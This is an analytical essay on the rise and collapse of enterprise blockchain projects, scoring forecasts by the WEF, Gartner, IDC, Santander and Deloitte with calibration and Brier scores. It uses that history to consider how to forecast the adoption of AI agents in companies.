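# What the Rise and Fall of Enterprise Blockchain Can Teach Forecasters of AI Adoption in Institutions

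## Enterprise blockchain, AI agents and the idea of calibration

Enterprise blockchain lets several organisations that know one another keep a single shared record of their transactions, open only to approved members. Banks, insurers, shipping lines and stock exchanges began trying it around 2015, and many hoped it would remove much of the paperwork and double-checking between firms. By the end of 2023, most of the best-known projects had closed.

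AI agents are newer than enterprise blockchain and quite different from it. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by using other programs, with limited human direction. Companies are now trying agents on office work, and forecasters are again guessing how fast a new technology will spread through large institutions. The blockchain episode is nearly finished, so we can compare what people expected with what happened. Whether that comparison helps with AI agents depends on what firms wanted from blockchain and on what counts as a correct forecast.

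### One container, thirty sets of records

Shipping is the clearest example of the problem. For *Avocados Crossing Borders*, Jensen, Vatrapu and Bjørn-Andersen (2018) followed twelve refrigerated shipments of avocados from Kenya to the Netherlands, a trip of 24 to 34 days. Each shipment involved at least forty actors in more than thirty organisations across seven countries, and generated over a hundred documents or pieces of information, held in more than thirty separate computer systems. Staff moved these between firms by email, phone and courier, often retyping them at the other end. Missing information caused delays or other trouble for six of the twelve shipments, and one missing plant-health certificate held up a container for a day and a half.

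Every firm in such a chain keeps its own records and pays people to compare them with everyone else's, which accountants call reconciliation. Jovanovic, Kostić and colleagues (2022), in *Managing a blockchain-based platform ecosystem for industry-wide adoption*, quote a Maersk executive recalling a colleague's remark that "We are all connected, only not to each other." A manager at the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev told them about customs offices that accept stamps in black ink but reject them in blue. When the company forgets and uses the wrong color, the container sits in port at $150 a day until a new document arrives by post.

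Part of the trouble is the number of links needed between organisations' systems. Among thirty organisations there are 435 possible pairs. Most pairs never deal with each other, but a port terminal may still have to connect its systems to fifteen shippers one at a time. If all thirty connect to one shared record, they need thirty links.

How much money this would save was less clear. Jensen and colleagues, relying on an older general estimate, put the administrative cost of crossing borders at about twice the cost of physical transport. Unlock Blockchain reported that in an early test by Maersk and IBM, shipping a container of flowers cost $2,000 and the paperwork about $300, or roughly 15% of the shipping cost. Paperwork is only part of the cost of crossing a border, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable, but a more than tenfold difference between them is a reason to be cautious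 about claimed savings.

### How a shared ledger works

A shared ledger is a list of transactions that several parties hold in identical copies and add to under common rules. IBM's *The paper trail of a shipping container* (2017) sketches how one would work for a container of flowers, and *Hyperledger Fabric* (Androulaki, Barger and colleagues, 2018) describes the open-source software that Maersk and IBM used. Together, the two sources give roughly the following steps.

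1. The members agree who may join and whose approval each kind of entry needs. Each member runs a computer that holds its own copy of the ledger.
2. The grower packs the container and submits an entry recording it. The grower signs the entry with a private key, a secret number that only the grower holds. Other members check the signature with a matching public key.
3. Customs and the plant-health inspectors add their approvals electronically. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on the ledger, checks that the approvals are complete and marks the container as released.
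4. The network puts new entries into one agreed order and bundles them into a block. Every member's computer checks the block and adds it to its copy.
5. Each block carries a hash of the block before it. A hash is a short string of characters that a formula computes from the contents, and altering a single letter of the contents produces a completely different string. Anyone who rewrites last week's approval breaks the link to every later block, and the other members' copies expose the change.
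6. In Rotterdam the carrier, customs and the retailer all look at matching records. The retailer signs for the flowers.

The ledger protects an entry from later tampering but does not make it true. If the packer records a thousand boxes and loads nine hundred, every copy of the ledger will show a thousand. Jensen and colleagues noticed that the bill of lading, the main shipping document in the avocado trade they studied, stated only what the container was "said to contain". A blockchain would preserve that statement without checking the container's contents.

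Bitcoin uses the same chain of blocks on a public network. Anyone can join under a pseudonym, read every entry and compete to add the next block. Because nobody can vouch for strangers, a participant must use computing power to solve a puzzle before adding a block, and earns new coins for adding it. The computing power needed makes cheating expensive. A members-only, or "permissioned", network can drop both the puzzle and the coins, because its members have identified themselves and can expel or sue anyone who cheats. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, compares public networks to the internet and members-only ones to a company intranet. Some members-only networks also hide a transaction's contents from everyone except the parties to it, which matters when the other members include competitors.

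Members-only networks are also fast. Androulaki and colleagues measured more than 3,500 transactions a second. TradeLens, the shipping platform that Maersk and IBM announced in 2018, was then taking in about a million events a day, or roughly twelve a second, according to *Blockchain in Global Supply Chains and Cross Border Trade* (2019). A lack of speed is therefore unlikely to have held it back.

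But someone has to decide who can join. Yaga and colleagues point out that if a single organisation controls who writes to the ledger, the others have to trust that organisation, which the technology was meant to make unnecessary. The usual answer was a consortium, a group of firms, often competitors, that jointly funds and governs the shared system. *Decentralizing Trust* (2025) adds that the members may have different incentives.

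People used the word "blockchain" loosely. The *2nd Global Enterprise Blockchain Benchmarking Study* (Rauchs, Blandin and colleagues, 2019) examined 67 live networks for the University of Cambridge. Only 3% let independent parties agree on the record with no one in charge, and another 20% were moving that way. The remaining 77% shared little with such systems beyond some components and the vocabulary. So the closure of a "blockchain project" is often poor evidence about blockchain itself, though it may be better evidence about whether companies will share a system at all.

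In the same study, 72% of the live networks served mainly to cut costs by reducing reconciliation, but 69% of the participants surveyed gave new revenue as their key reason for joining.

### From the first tests to the closures

In September 2015 nine large banks, including Goldman Sachs and Barclays, joined the New York firm R3 to work on a common design (Kelly, *Nine of world's biggest banks join to form blockchain partnership*, 2015). The next year Barclays issued the first blockchain letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay an exporter once the right documents arrive), which Wass (2022) says cut a process of up to twenty days to under four hours. Maersk and IBM tracked flowers, oranges and pineapples into Rotterdam, according to MIT Technology Review's *The World's Largest Shipping Company Trials Blockchain to Track Cargo*. Rauchs and colleagues describe 2017 as a time of half-hearted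 experiments announced with great fanfare, and date the surge of live launches to mid-2018. Four years later, in June 2022, the trade-finance network we.trade shut down. That November Maersk (2022) announced the end of TradeLens, and ASX (2022), which runs Australia's main stock exchange, wrote off A$245–255 million on its new settlement system. Marco Polo, another trade-finance network, had run out of cash by early 2023, according to Global Trade Review's *Marco Polo brings in liquidators as funds run dry*. A third, Contour, closed in November 2023 after its bank shareholders declined to put in enough money, according to Documentary Credit World's *Contour Latest TF Platform to Cease Operations* (2023). Ledger Insights counted Komgo as the only survivor of the four big trade-finance networks of 2019.

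### What an AI agent does in an office

If a supplier emailed an invoice for forty cartons of printer paper, a clerk would open the purchase order, look up what the warehouse received, and pay if all three records matched.

To give this job to an agent, a company connects an AI model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, to its email, purchasing and accounting software and gives it written instructions. The model outputs a request to look up the order. A surrounding program runs the request and returns the result to the model as text, and the model outputs the next request. This repeats until the task is complete or the instructions call for a person. If the warehouse logged only thirty-six cartons, the agent might hold the payment, draft an email asking the supplier for a corrected bill, and put the case in a clerk's queue.

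Ordinary accounting software can also match invoices, provided they arrive in an expected layout and any errors are ones the programmer foresaw. Companies want agents for the irregular cases. Agents can handle these because they choose their own next step, but that also means they can choose a bad one, such as paying an invoice they should have rejected.

Enterprise blockchain and AI agents can both be used to reduce the work of reconciling records. A shared ledger was supposed to make reconciliation unnecessary by giving everyone one record, while an agent leaves the separate records in place and compares them. One company can therefore install an agent without asking anyone else, whereas a shared ledger is no more than an ordinary database until other companies join.

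### Announcement, trial and adoption

Rauchs and colleagues divide a project's life after initial exploration into a proof of concept, a pilot and production, and these stages fit both enterprise blockchain and AI agents.

| Stage | Shared ledger for containers | AI agent for invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept: a test of feasibility | Two firms record one flower shipment while the paper travels as usual | The agent processes 200 old invoices that clerks have already settled |
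| Pilot: a trial under realistic conditions | Exporters, a port and customs use the ledger on one route for some months | The agent handles one department's new invoices and a clerk approves every payment |
| Production: routine live use | Staff rely on the ledger and stop sending paper | The agent handles invoices daily and clerks see only the exceptions |

A company can announce a project before the first test or long after the last, so an announcement does not mark a stage of adoption. *Blockchain in Global Supply Chains and Cross Border Trade* reports that 94 organisations were actively involved in TradeLens or had agreed to join, which does not show how many were using it. The Barclays letter of credit was a real transaction that proved the method was feasible and faster, but it could not show whether banks would routinely issue letters that way.

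Adoption means routine use in live work, which a launch does not guarantee. Rauchs and colleagues count a network as "in production" once its members have fully deployed it, but say that most live networks had yet to see extensive use. Contour had passed every stage, but a source told Ledger Insights in 2023 that it was processing 60 to 70 transactions a month.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. It is hard to judge from a single project. A forecaster who gives a pilot a 70% chance of reaching routine use may simply have been unlucky if it fails, but bad luck is a less plausible explanation for a mismatch across many forecasts.

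Suppose that in 2018 an analyst looked at twenty blockchain pilots and gave each a 70% chance of being in routine use five years later. If she was well calibrated, about fourteen would be. Luck would typically shift that count by about two in either direction (the standard deviation, √(20 × 0.7 × 0.3)), so twelve would be consistent with good calibration. Four would be hard to explain by luck, and would mean her forecasts were fifty percentage points too high. This calculation assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently. Pilots that depend on the same few banks or the same software tend to fail together, so twenty of them provide less evidence than twenty independent ones would.

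Suppose the same analyst forecasts twenty AI agent projects in 2026. She could say 70% again and repeat her mistake, or she could conclude that big corporate technology projects fail and say 20%. If twelve of the twenty reach routine use, the 20% forecast will have been forty points too low.

Calibration is only part of forecasting skill. If a fifth of all projects succeed, an analyst who gives every project a 20% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone choose between projects.

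A forecaster would look at an older technology because AI agents have not yet produced enough outcomes to score. The median blockchain network in the Cambridge sample took 25 months to get from proof of concept to production. At that pace, an agent project that began its proof of concept in January 2025 would go live in February 2027. Agents may well move faster, since a company can install one on its own, but many agent projects are still running, while blockchain projects have mostly finished. Forecasters call a set of comparable past cases a reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within it the base rate. An analyst who chose email or the spreadsheet as the reference class would start from a much higher base rate of success.

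In March 2026 NEXT, a technology conference that had hosted blockchain enthusiasts since 2016, published *We were wrong about blockchain. We're making the same mistake with AI*. The conference had stopped covering blockchain after 2022 without a post-mortem, and it now sees the same pattern in how people talk about AI. It also grants that AI's adoption is more genuine and its economic value more real. If the adoption is more genuine, a forecaster who applies blockchain's failure rate to AI agents will underestimate their adoption, however familiar the talk sounds. The question is whether observers of AI agents are repeating the errors made about enterprise blockchain or overcorrecting for them.

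## What was forecast for enterprise blockchain, and how the forecasts scored

The same few blockchain forecasts appeared repeatedly in presentations and press releases from 2015 onwards: a share of world GDP, trillions of dollars of "business value", billions in yearly spending, and billions in savings for banks. Most had no probability attached, and some were not clearly defined. The forecast for the share of world GDP is the easiest to score because it came from a survey that set a deadline for it.

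### What 816 technology executives and experts expected

In March 2015 the World Economic Forum asked people in the technology sector when 21 "tipping points", moments when a technology reaches mainstream society, would arrive. It received 816 responses and published the results that September in *Deep Shift* (2015). For each tipping point, respondents chose a range of dates, from "it has already happened" to more than twenty years away, or answered "never".

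Two of the tipping points concerned blockchains. Of the respondents, 57.9% expected 10% of world GDP to be "stored on blockchain technology" by 2025, and 73.1% expected a government to have collected tax through a blockchain for the first time by then.

The Forum also published an average date for each tipping point, calculated after excluding everyone who had answered "never". For the GDP item, 20.4% had answered "never", and the average among the rest was 2027. A reader could easily mistake that for the date when the whole group expected it to happen. In an appendix, the Forum considered giving "never" an arbitrary number such as 50, but rejected this as less sound. If "never" counts as 50 years, which is indeed arbitrary, the average wait becomes 0.796 × 12 + 0.204 × 50, or just under 20 years, and the date moves from 2027 to about 2035.

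The 57.9% is the share who answered "10 years" or less, apparently with the "never" group counted in the total. If the Forum left that group out here too, the share among all respondents was about 46%.

Either share is high for such an ambitious target. The Forum put the value of all bitcoin at about $20 billion, or 0.025% of world GDP. Reaching 10% meant growing four hundredfold relative to the economy, or about 82% a year for ten years. The total value of cryptocurrencies peaked in late 2025 at a little over $4 trillion, still less than 4% of world GDP. Nearly all of that was coins that investors held and traded. The shared business records that banks and shipping lines were building have no market price, so they would hardly have registered in this measure even if they had succeeded.

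### Scoring the survey

The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared gap between a forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast made with complete certainty that turns out wrong scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The GDP item did not happen, so the forecast scores 0.579², or 0.335. If it had happened, the score would have been (0.579 − 1)², or 0.177.

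Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecaster who says *p* can expect a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse. The second term is luck, which the forecaster can't control. The score on a single item mixes the two, so it helps to score all 21.

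The table uses the end of 2025 as the deadline. It marks an item "no" only where the outcome fell so far short that the answer is no on any reasonable reading of the wording. Where the answer depends on the reading, the table gives the score if the item happened, then the score if it did not.

| Tipping point | Expected by 2025 | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of people wear clothes connected to the internet | 91.2% | Disputed | 0.01 or 0.83 |
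| 90% of people have free, unlimited storage | 91.0% | No | 0.83 |
| 1 trillion sensors connected to the internet | 89.2% | Disputed | 0.01 or 0.80 |
| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 86.5% | Disputed | 0.02 or 0.75 |
| 10% of reading glasses connected to the internet | 85.5% | No | 0.73 |
| 80% of people have a digital presence | 84.4% | No | 0.71 |
| First 3D-printed car in production | 84.1% | Disputed | 0.03 or 0.71 |
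| First government to replace its census with big data | 82.9% | Disputed | 0.03 or 0.69 |
| First implantable mobile phone on sale | 81.7% | No | 0.67 |
| 5% of consumer products printed in 3D | 81.1% | No | 0.66 |
| 90% of the population use smartphones | 80.7% | Disputed | 0.04 or 0.65 |
| 90% of the population have regular internet access | 78.8% | No | 0.62 |
| Driverless cars are 10% of cars on US roads | 78.2% | No | 0.61 |
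| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 76.4% | No | 0.58 |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75.4% | Disputed | 0.06 or 0.57 |
| First government to collect tax via a blockchain | 73.1% | Disputed | 0.07 or 0.53 |
| Over half of home internet traffic is for appliances | 69.9% | No | 0.49 |
| More trips by car sharing than in private cars | 67.2% | No | 0.45 |
| First city of over 50,000 people with no traffic lights | 63.7% | Disputed | 0.13 or 0.41 |
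| 10% of world GDP stored on blockchains | 57.9% | No | 0.34 |
| First AI machine on a corporate board | 45.2% | Disputed | 0.30 or 0.20 |

Roughly a quarter of the world's people were still offline in 2025, so the forecasts for storage, digital presence and internet access were wrong. Nobody was selling an implantable phone, and there were only thousands of driverless taxis on roads with well over 200 million cars.

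Most of the disputed items were loosely worded. Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, had more than 50,000 people and no traffic lights well before 2015, but the Forum clearly meant a city whose cars and junctions were online. Denmark stopped sending out census forms in 1981 and has since counted its population from government registers, which may or may not count as "big data". The Forum named Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as closest to the tipping point for smartphones, so reaching it in one country may have been enough.

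Even so, the survey's forecasts were poor. If the shares were well-calibrated probabilities, about sixteen tipping points would have arrived, but eleven clearly did not, which leaves at most ten that did. The average Brier score is 0.35 if every disputed item is resolved in the respondents' favor and 0.62 if every one is resolved against them. Someone who had answered 50% to everything would have done better, with a score of 0.25.

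The GDP item has the lowest, and therefore best, score of the eleven clear failures, and the other ten average 0.64. Its score is low because one respondent in five thought it would never happen, though most of the others still expected it too soon. The two blockchain items together would score worse than the other nineteen only if the tax item failed and almost every disputed item elsewhere came true. The same respondents were at least as wrong about reading glasses, which an explanation specific to blockchain would not account for.

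The respondents also seem to have underrated the difference between doing something once and doing it widely. Eight of the items describe a first example of something, and thirteen describe a large number or share. The respondents' average expectation was 74% for the firsts and 79% for the large numbers or shares. At least nine of the thirteen failed.

There are two reasons to judge the Forum's respondents less harshly. First, the share of respondents who expect an event isn't a probability, so they may have been less sure than the table makes them look. Suppose 80% of a group think an event is 60% likely and the other 20% think it is 30% likely. If each is asked whether it will happen, 80% will say yes, but the group's average probability is 54%. If the event doesn't happen, the share scores 0.64 and the average probability scores 0.29. Second, the items overlap, like pilots that depend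 on the same few banks. Slow growth in internet access makes several items fail at once.

### Paying tax in bitcoin

The tax item scores 0.07 if it happened and 0.53 if it did not, so the reading matters a great deal.

Evidence for a yes comes from Switzerland and the United States. The city of Zug has accepted bitcoin for tax since 2016, and the surrounding canton began accepting cryptocurrency payments of up to 100,000 francs in February 2021, according to The Block's *Swiss canton Zug now accepts bitcoin and ether for tax payments* (2021). The Canton of Zug's *Canton Zug to accept cryptocurrencies for tax payment beginning in 2021* (2020) announced the plan and called the canton the first in Switzerland to do so. Ohio opened a website in 2018 where businesses could pay 23 state taxes in cryptocurrency.

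The government's own money did not move on a blockchain in any of these places. The Ohio Attorney General's *Opinion No. 2019-033* (2019) describes how a business paid a company called BitPay in cryptocurrency. BitPay guaranteed the price while it processed the payment, converted it to dollars, and sent the dollars to the state's bank account through the ordinary clearing system, so the treasury never held any cryptocurrency. The canton of Zug uses a broker, Bitcoin Suisse, in the same way. In an example from the canton's *Tax payments with cryptocurrencies*, a taxpayer pays on the first of the month, the tax office receives Swiss francs on the second, and the broker charges the taxpayer a 1% fee.

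So the taxpayer's half of the transaction ran over a blockchain and the government's half ran through a bank. The Forum had described new taxes "built into the blockchain itself", such as a small charge that the system deducts from every transaction, and neither Ohio nor Zug introduced such a tax. The two cases count as tax collected "via a blockchain" only on a loose reading. They don't satisfy the item on the stricter reading, which fits the Forum's explanation better.

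Ohio also shows that a "first" may be weak evidence of adoption. The new state treasurer suspended the service after less than a year, when fewer than ten businesses had paid through it, according to Ideastream Public Media's *Treasurer Suspends Program Allowing Ohioans To Pay Taxes In Bitcoin* (2019). The attorney general then concluded that the previous treasurer should have obtained a state board's approval before opening it. The treasurer who had suspended the service later asked that board for permission to try again, according to the Ohio Treasurer's *Sprague, LaRose Call on State Board of Deposit to Authorize Cryptocurrency Payments*.

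### The two AI items

Respondents thought an AI on a corporate board was less likely than anything else on the list. 45.2% expected one by 2025, and 30.5% answered "never".

In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, named an AI system called SKAI as an independent voting member of its board (Samruk-Kazyna, *First in the Region*, 2025). Euronews (2025) reported that the fund had trained SKAI on internal documents going back to 2008 and that SKAI could vote on strategy, finance and governance. SKAI took part in its first board meeting on 17 October, chaired by the prime minister (Samruk-Kazyna, *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, 2025).

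That satisfies the wording if the deadline was the end of 2025. But the survey took place in March 2015, and "10 years" from then ended in March 2025, seven months too early for SKAI. It is also unclear how much weight the other directors give SKAI's vote. The forecast was near 50%, so it scores close to 0.25 whether or not it is counted as correct.

The item on audits is harder to settle. Accounting firms used AI for parts of their work by 2025, and people still signed the audits. The 75.4% who expected it were probably right if "performed by AI" means that software did some of the checking, but wrong if it means that software did the audit. The item didn't specify how much of the job the AI had to do, as forecasts about AI at work need to.

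### Gartner's business value

In mid-2019 the research firm Gartner (2019) forecast that the business value added by blockchain would grow to slightly more than $176 billion by 2025 and then "surge to exceed $3.1 trillion by 2030". That implies growth of about 77% a year from 2025 to 2030. In the same press release, Gartner predicted that 90% of existing enterprise blockchain systems would need replacing by 2021.

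The first number was already at least a year old. *Blockchain and Crypto Currencies* (Stoudt-Hansen, 2018), the slides for a Gartner briefing in Minnesota, includes no calculation for the number, which appears on an early slide followed by the question "Will you own the gold mine? Or be undermined?"

In October 2019 Gartner published the $3.1 trillion figure again, this time with "half of it by 2025". That half, $1.55 trillion, was almost nine times the $176 billion it had forecast a few months earlier. Gartner did not mention the change. *The Real Business of Blockchain* (2020), a blog post about the Gartner book of the same name, repeated the larger forecast as "over half that amount by 2025".

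The two figures conflict even if $176 billion is the value for 2025 alone and $1.55 trillion is the running total up to then. BIIA's *Top Blockchain Challenges for CIOs* describes Gartner's forecast as an annual value, though neither of the 2019 press releases does. If the yearly value rose to $176 billion in 2025, the seven years from 2019 to 2025 would add up to less than 7 × $176 billion, or $1.23 trillion, and to far less at the growth rates Gartner was forecasting. Either at least one of the numbers was wrong when Gartner published it, or they measured different things.

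It is difficult to work out which, because Gartner did not define "business value" in either release. To value the time saved by the 2016 Barclays letter of credit, for example, an analyst has to decide what a day is worth and whether to count it for the bank, the exporter or both. The analyst also has to guess what would have happened without the blockchain. If the bank could have saved most of the time by emailing scanned documents, then most of the value did not come from the blockchain. No statistical office collects such figures and no company reports them in its accounts.

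It's unclear how much of the forecast concerned enterprise blockchain. Invest in Blockchain, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that Gartner expected nearly a quarter of the total to come from digital cash, and pointed to coins planned by JPMorgan and Facebook, though Facebook's coin never launched.

Still, the October release makes one testable claim. Gartner tied the half due by 2025 to "applications designed for operational improvement", which describes the trade-finance and shipping networks well. Most of the best-known networks had closed well before 2025. It is hard to see where $1.55 trillion, or even $176 billion, would have come from, even if some company saved a lot of money with a blockchain.

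### IDC's spending forecasts

Spending is easier to define than value. IDC, another market research firm, began publishing a twice-yearly guide to blockchain spending in January 2018. The guide left out spending on cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin, so its series is a better measure of enterprise blockchain than the Forum's GDP item.

IDC's first guide was *Worldwide Blockchain Spending Growing to $9.2 Billion in 2021* (2018), followed six months later by *Worldwide spending on blockchain forecast to reach $11.7 billion in 2022* (2018). Unlock Blockchain's *Blockchain Global Spending to reach $2.9 billion in 2019* (2019) reports the early 2019 update. IDC published further updates in August 2019 (IDC, 2019), April 2020 (IDC, 2020), September 2020 (*Blockchain Solutions Will Continue to See Robust Investments*, 2020) and April 2021 (*Global Spending on Blockchain Solutions Forecast to be Nearly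 $19 Billion*, 2021).

The table gives each guide's figures in billions of dollars. Reading down a column shows how IDC changed its mind about one year.

| Published | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 2.1 | | | 9.2 | | | |
| July 2018 | 1.5 | | | | 11.7 | | |
| Early 2019 | 1.5 | 2.9 | | | 12.4 | | |
| August 2019 | 1.5 | 2.7 | | | | 15.9 | |
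| April 2020 | | 2.7 | 4.3 | | | 14.4 | |
| September 2020 | | | 4.1 | | | | 17.9 |
| April 2021 | | | | 6.6 | | | 19.0 |

IDC lowered its forecast for each year as that year approached. It cut the 2018 figure by 29% within six months, the 2019 figure by 7%, the 2020 figure by 5%, and the 2021 figure by 28% over a little more than three years. Meanwhile, the headline number, which was for the most distant year in each forecast, rose from $9.2 billion to $19 billion. It fell only once, in April 2020, when IDC took the pandemic into account.

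Most of that rise came from extending the forecast period. Each extension added another year of growth, so the headline figure could go up while the outlook got worse. IDC's expected growth rate, a clearer measure of the outlook, fell from 81% a year over five years in January 2018 to 46% in September 2020. Readers could have learned from Ledger Insights' *IDC forecasts enterprise blockchain spend at $15.9 billion by 2023* (2019) that the figure for 2019 had slipped, but its title, like IDC's own, featured the larger number.

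A 28% miss on 2021 is not terrible by the standards of technology forecasts. If spending grows by about 40% a year, as IDC expected after 2021, a miss of that size puts it about a year behind the forecast, and the pandemic caused some of that delay. The $6.6 billion was itself a forecast, published in April 2021, so the final miss may have been larger or smaller.

IDC also produced the estimates of past spending against which its forecasts are scored. In July 2018 it put 2018 spending at $1.5 billion, "double the amount spent in 2017", which implies about $750 million for 2017. Six months earlier it had put the 2017 figure at $945 million. Worldwide blockchain revenues fell 35% between 2018 and 2020, according to ABI Research's *Blockchain Markets Take US$2.8 Billion Hit*, while IDC's figure nearly tripled. If the $2.8 billion in that title is the 35% drop, ABI's figure for 2018 was about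 $8 billion, more than five times IDC's. The two firms were probably counting different things, and ABI discussed the collapse of cryptocurrencies as one cause of the decline.

A larger problem is that most of the spending was on IT and business services, which made up about 75% of the total in IDC's first guide and more than two thirds in its last. Roughly $4.4 billion of the $6.6 billion for 2021 would therefore have gone on services such as consulting and building systems, and much less on blockchain software or hardware. Payments to consultants count even if the pilot they work on never goes live. Any payments the Australian stock exchange made to outside suppliers for its abandoned settlement system are the kind of spending IDC's guides tracked.

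So the spending forecasts could come roughly true while adoption failed. IDC's analysts treated spending and adoption as closely linked. They called 2018 the year of a "huge leap" to full deployments, said 2019 would be "a year of mainstream adoption", and in August 2019 said adoption had "quietly reached a tipping point". At the time, the Cambridge researchers were reporting that most live networks were not yet used extensively.

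IDC's numbers give a rough check on Gartner's. IDC's latest figures for each year, with 2022 and 2023 filled in at a steady growth rate, put total expected spending from 2018 to 2024 at about $57 billion. Blockchain would have had to return about three times that amount to meet Gartner's smaller forecast, and 27 times that amount to meet the larger one.

### What banks were supposed to save

The oldest of the widely quoted savings estimates came from *The Fintech 2.0 Paper*, which Santander's venture fund, Santander InnoVentures, published on 15 June 2015 with the consultancy Oliver Wyman and the investment firm Anthemis. The press release, *Fintech 2.0 Paper highlights the multi-billion dollar opportunity* (2015), presented it as a call for banks and start-ups to work together. *The Fintech 2.0 Paper* estimated that distributed ledgers, the family of technology that includes blockchains,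 could cut what banks spend on infrastructure for cross-border payments, securities trading and regulatory compliance by $15–20 billion a year by 2022.

A footnote lists the sources, including World Bank figures on remittances, the World Federation of Exchanges and Oliver Wyman's own analysis. The paper shows no calculation, so readers can't tell how much of the saving was expected to come from payments and how much from the other two, or what share of banks would have to join. The partners had a financial interest in the estimate. Santander's fund and Anthemis invested in financial start-ups, and Anthemis's portfolio included Eris Industries, a ledger company the paper mentions as promising.

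Banks' financial statements can't show whether the forecast savings arrived. The same paper puts the yearly revenue of the world's 300 largest banks at $3.8 trillion, so a saving of $15–20 billion would be around half of one percent of that. It couldn't be distinguished from the effects of ordinary changes in wages, interest rates and exchange rates. The only way to check is to look at the systems that were meant to produce the savings.

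Those systems look far too small to have saved banks $15–20 billion in 2022. Banking accounted for nearly 30% of blockchain spending in IDC's 2021 guide, or about $2 billion. The savings would have had to be roughly eight to ten times that amount, and most of the projects were still trials. Santander and its partners' most detailed example was securities settlement, for which they diagrammed each step after a trade. The Australian exchange abandoned its attempt to settle trades on a blockchain in 2022, the year by which the savings were due. We.trade, a trade-finance network that banks had founded and owned, closed the same year.

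The estimate by Santander and its partners was probably far too high, though it was not plainly false because it gave only what the savings "could" be. If every large bank had moved its payments and trading onto shared ledgers by 2022, the savings might well have been about that large. Santander and its partners estimated what the technology would be worth if banks adopted it, without estimating how likely adoption was.

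## What company surveys measure, and how that differs from use

Company surveys seemed to offer the number missing from the savings estimates, because executives reported what their own firms were doing and planning. In May 2018 the consultancy Deloitte released one of the most widely quoted surveys, which one news site reported under the headline *Deloitte Says 74% of Global Executives See Compelling Business Case for Blockchain* (2018).

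### From the question to the headline

The 74% came from a narrower group than "global executives" suggests. Deloitte's *Breaking blockchain open* (2018) reports answers from 1,053 senior executives in seven countries, all at companies with yearly revenue of $500 million or more. Respondents also needed at least a broad understanding of blockchain and had to be able to comment on their company's plans to invest in it. This screening probably removed many of the people who would have answered no, because executives whose companies had never looked at blockchain had no plans to comment on.

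Deloitte's wording also grew stronger. In one passage, it reported that 34% of respondents said their company had "initiated some sort of blockchain deployment". A little later, it wrote that more than a third had already brought a blockchain system to production. In its press release, Deloitte wrote that 34% had "some blockchain system in production". A company can initiate a deployment by hiring two developers, whereas production means routine live use.

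The same month, Gartner published very different results from its 2018 survey of chief information officers, the executives who run a company's technology. Only 1% reported any kind of blockchain adoption, another 8% were experimenting or planning to start soon, and 77% had no interest or no plans. The survey covered the officers' whole technology agenda, so Gartner had no reason to look for people who already knew about blockchain.

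Gartner's figure was probably closer to the truth for companies in general. Deloitte's seven countries have thousands of companies with revenue above $500 million, so a third of them would be well over a thousand companies with a system in production. A year later, the Cambridge study covered 67 live networks. The comparison is rough, because one network can serve many companies and some companies built systems only for themselves, but it doesn't suggest that a third of large companies were using blockchain.

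### One economy at 25% and at 90%

Surveys can disagree this much even when everyone answers honestly. An imaginary economy might have 1,000 firms, of which 950 are small, with 10 workers each, and 50 are large, with 530 workers each. Small firms would then employ about 26% of its 36,000 workers. These proportions are close to those in the United States, where firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms and employ about 27% of workers, according to the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). The survey answers below are also invented.

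1. A statistical office asks every firm whether it used AI in its business in the last two weeks. 228 small firms and 22 large ones say yes, which is 250 out of 1,000, or **25%**.
2. A central bank takes the same answers but weights each firm by its number of workers. The firms that said yes employ 228 × 10 + 22 × 530 = 13,940 people, or **39%** of all workers. This is the share of people whose employer uses AI, and many of them may never touch it.
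3. A consultancy asks whether anyone in the company regularly uses AI for any task. Firms where a few people draft emails with a chatbot now say yes, bringing the total to 495 small firms and 45 large ones. They employ 28,800 people, or **80%** of workers.
4. The consultancy also relies on volunteers, and managers at firms that use AI are more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. If 9% of them reply, against 4% of the others, the result is (0.80 × 9) ÷ (0.80 × 9 + 0.20 × 4) = 7.2 ÷ 8, or **90%**.

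A journalist could label any of the four numbers "firms using AI." In this example, the survey question affects the result more than the weighting does. If the consultancy had counted each firm once, its looser question would still have given 54%.

The same seems to be true of real surveys. Allen compares the Census Bureau's business survey, in which about 18% of US firms used AI at the end of 2025, with a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, in which firms using AI employed 78% of workers. He thinks the biggest reason for the gap is probably that the two surveys sample and count firms differently. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in almost the same months, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Weighting accounts for 14 points of the 60-point gap. Most of the rest must come from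 differences in the questions, the people asked and the firms that replied.

### What blockchain executives planned, and what followed

In Deloitte's 2018 survey, 34% of respondents reported that their company had already deployed blockchain, and another 41% expected theirs to bring it into production within a year. Together, these would have made 75% by spring 2019, but Deloitte (2019) found 23%.

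The second sample covered twelve countries and included companies outside the United States with revenue as low as $100 million. Smaller companies probably lowered the share, but they can't account for the whole shortfall. If companies of the original kind had reached 75%, they could have made up at most 31% of the new sample (23 ÷ 75), even if no other company had deployed anything. Their actual share was probably larger, because five of the original seven countries were still in the survey and the American respondents faced the same revenue floor as before.

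Deloitte acknowledged in 2018 that its 2016 survey had suggested companies would move blockchain into production faster than they were actually doing.

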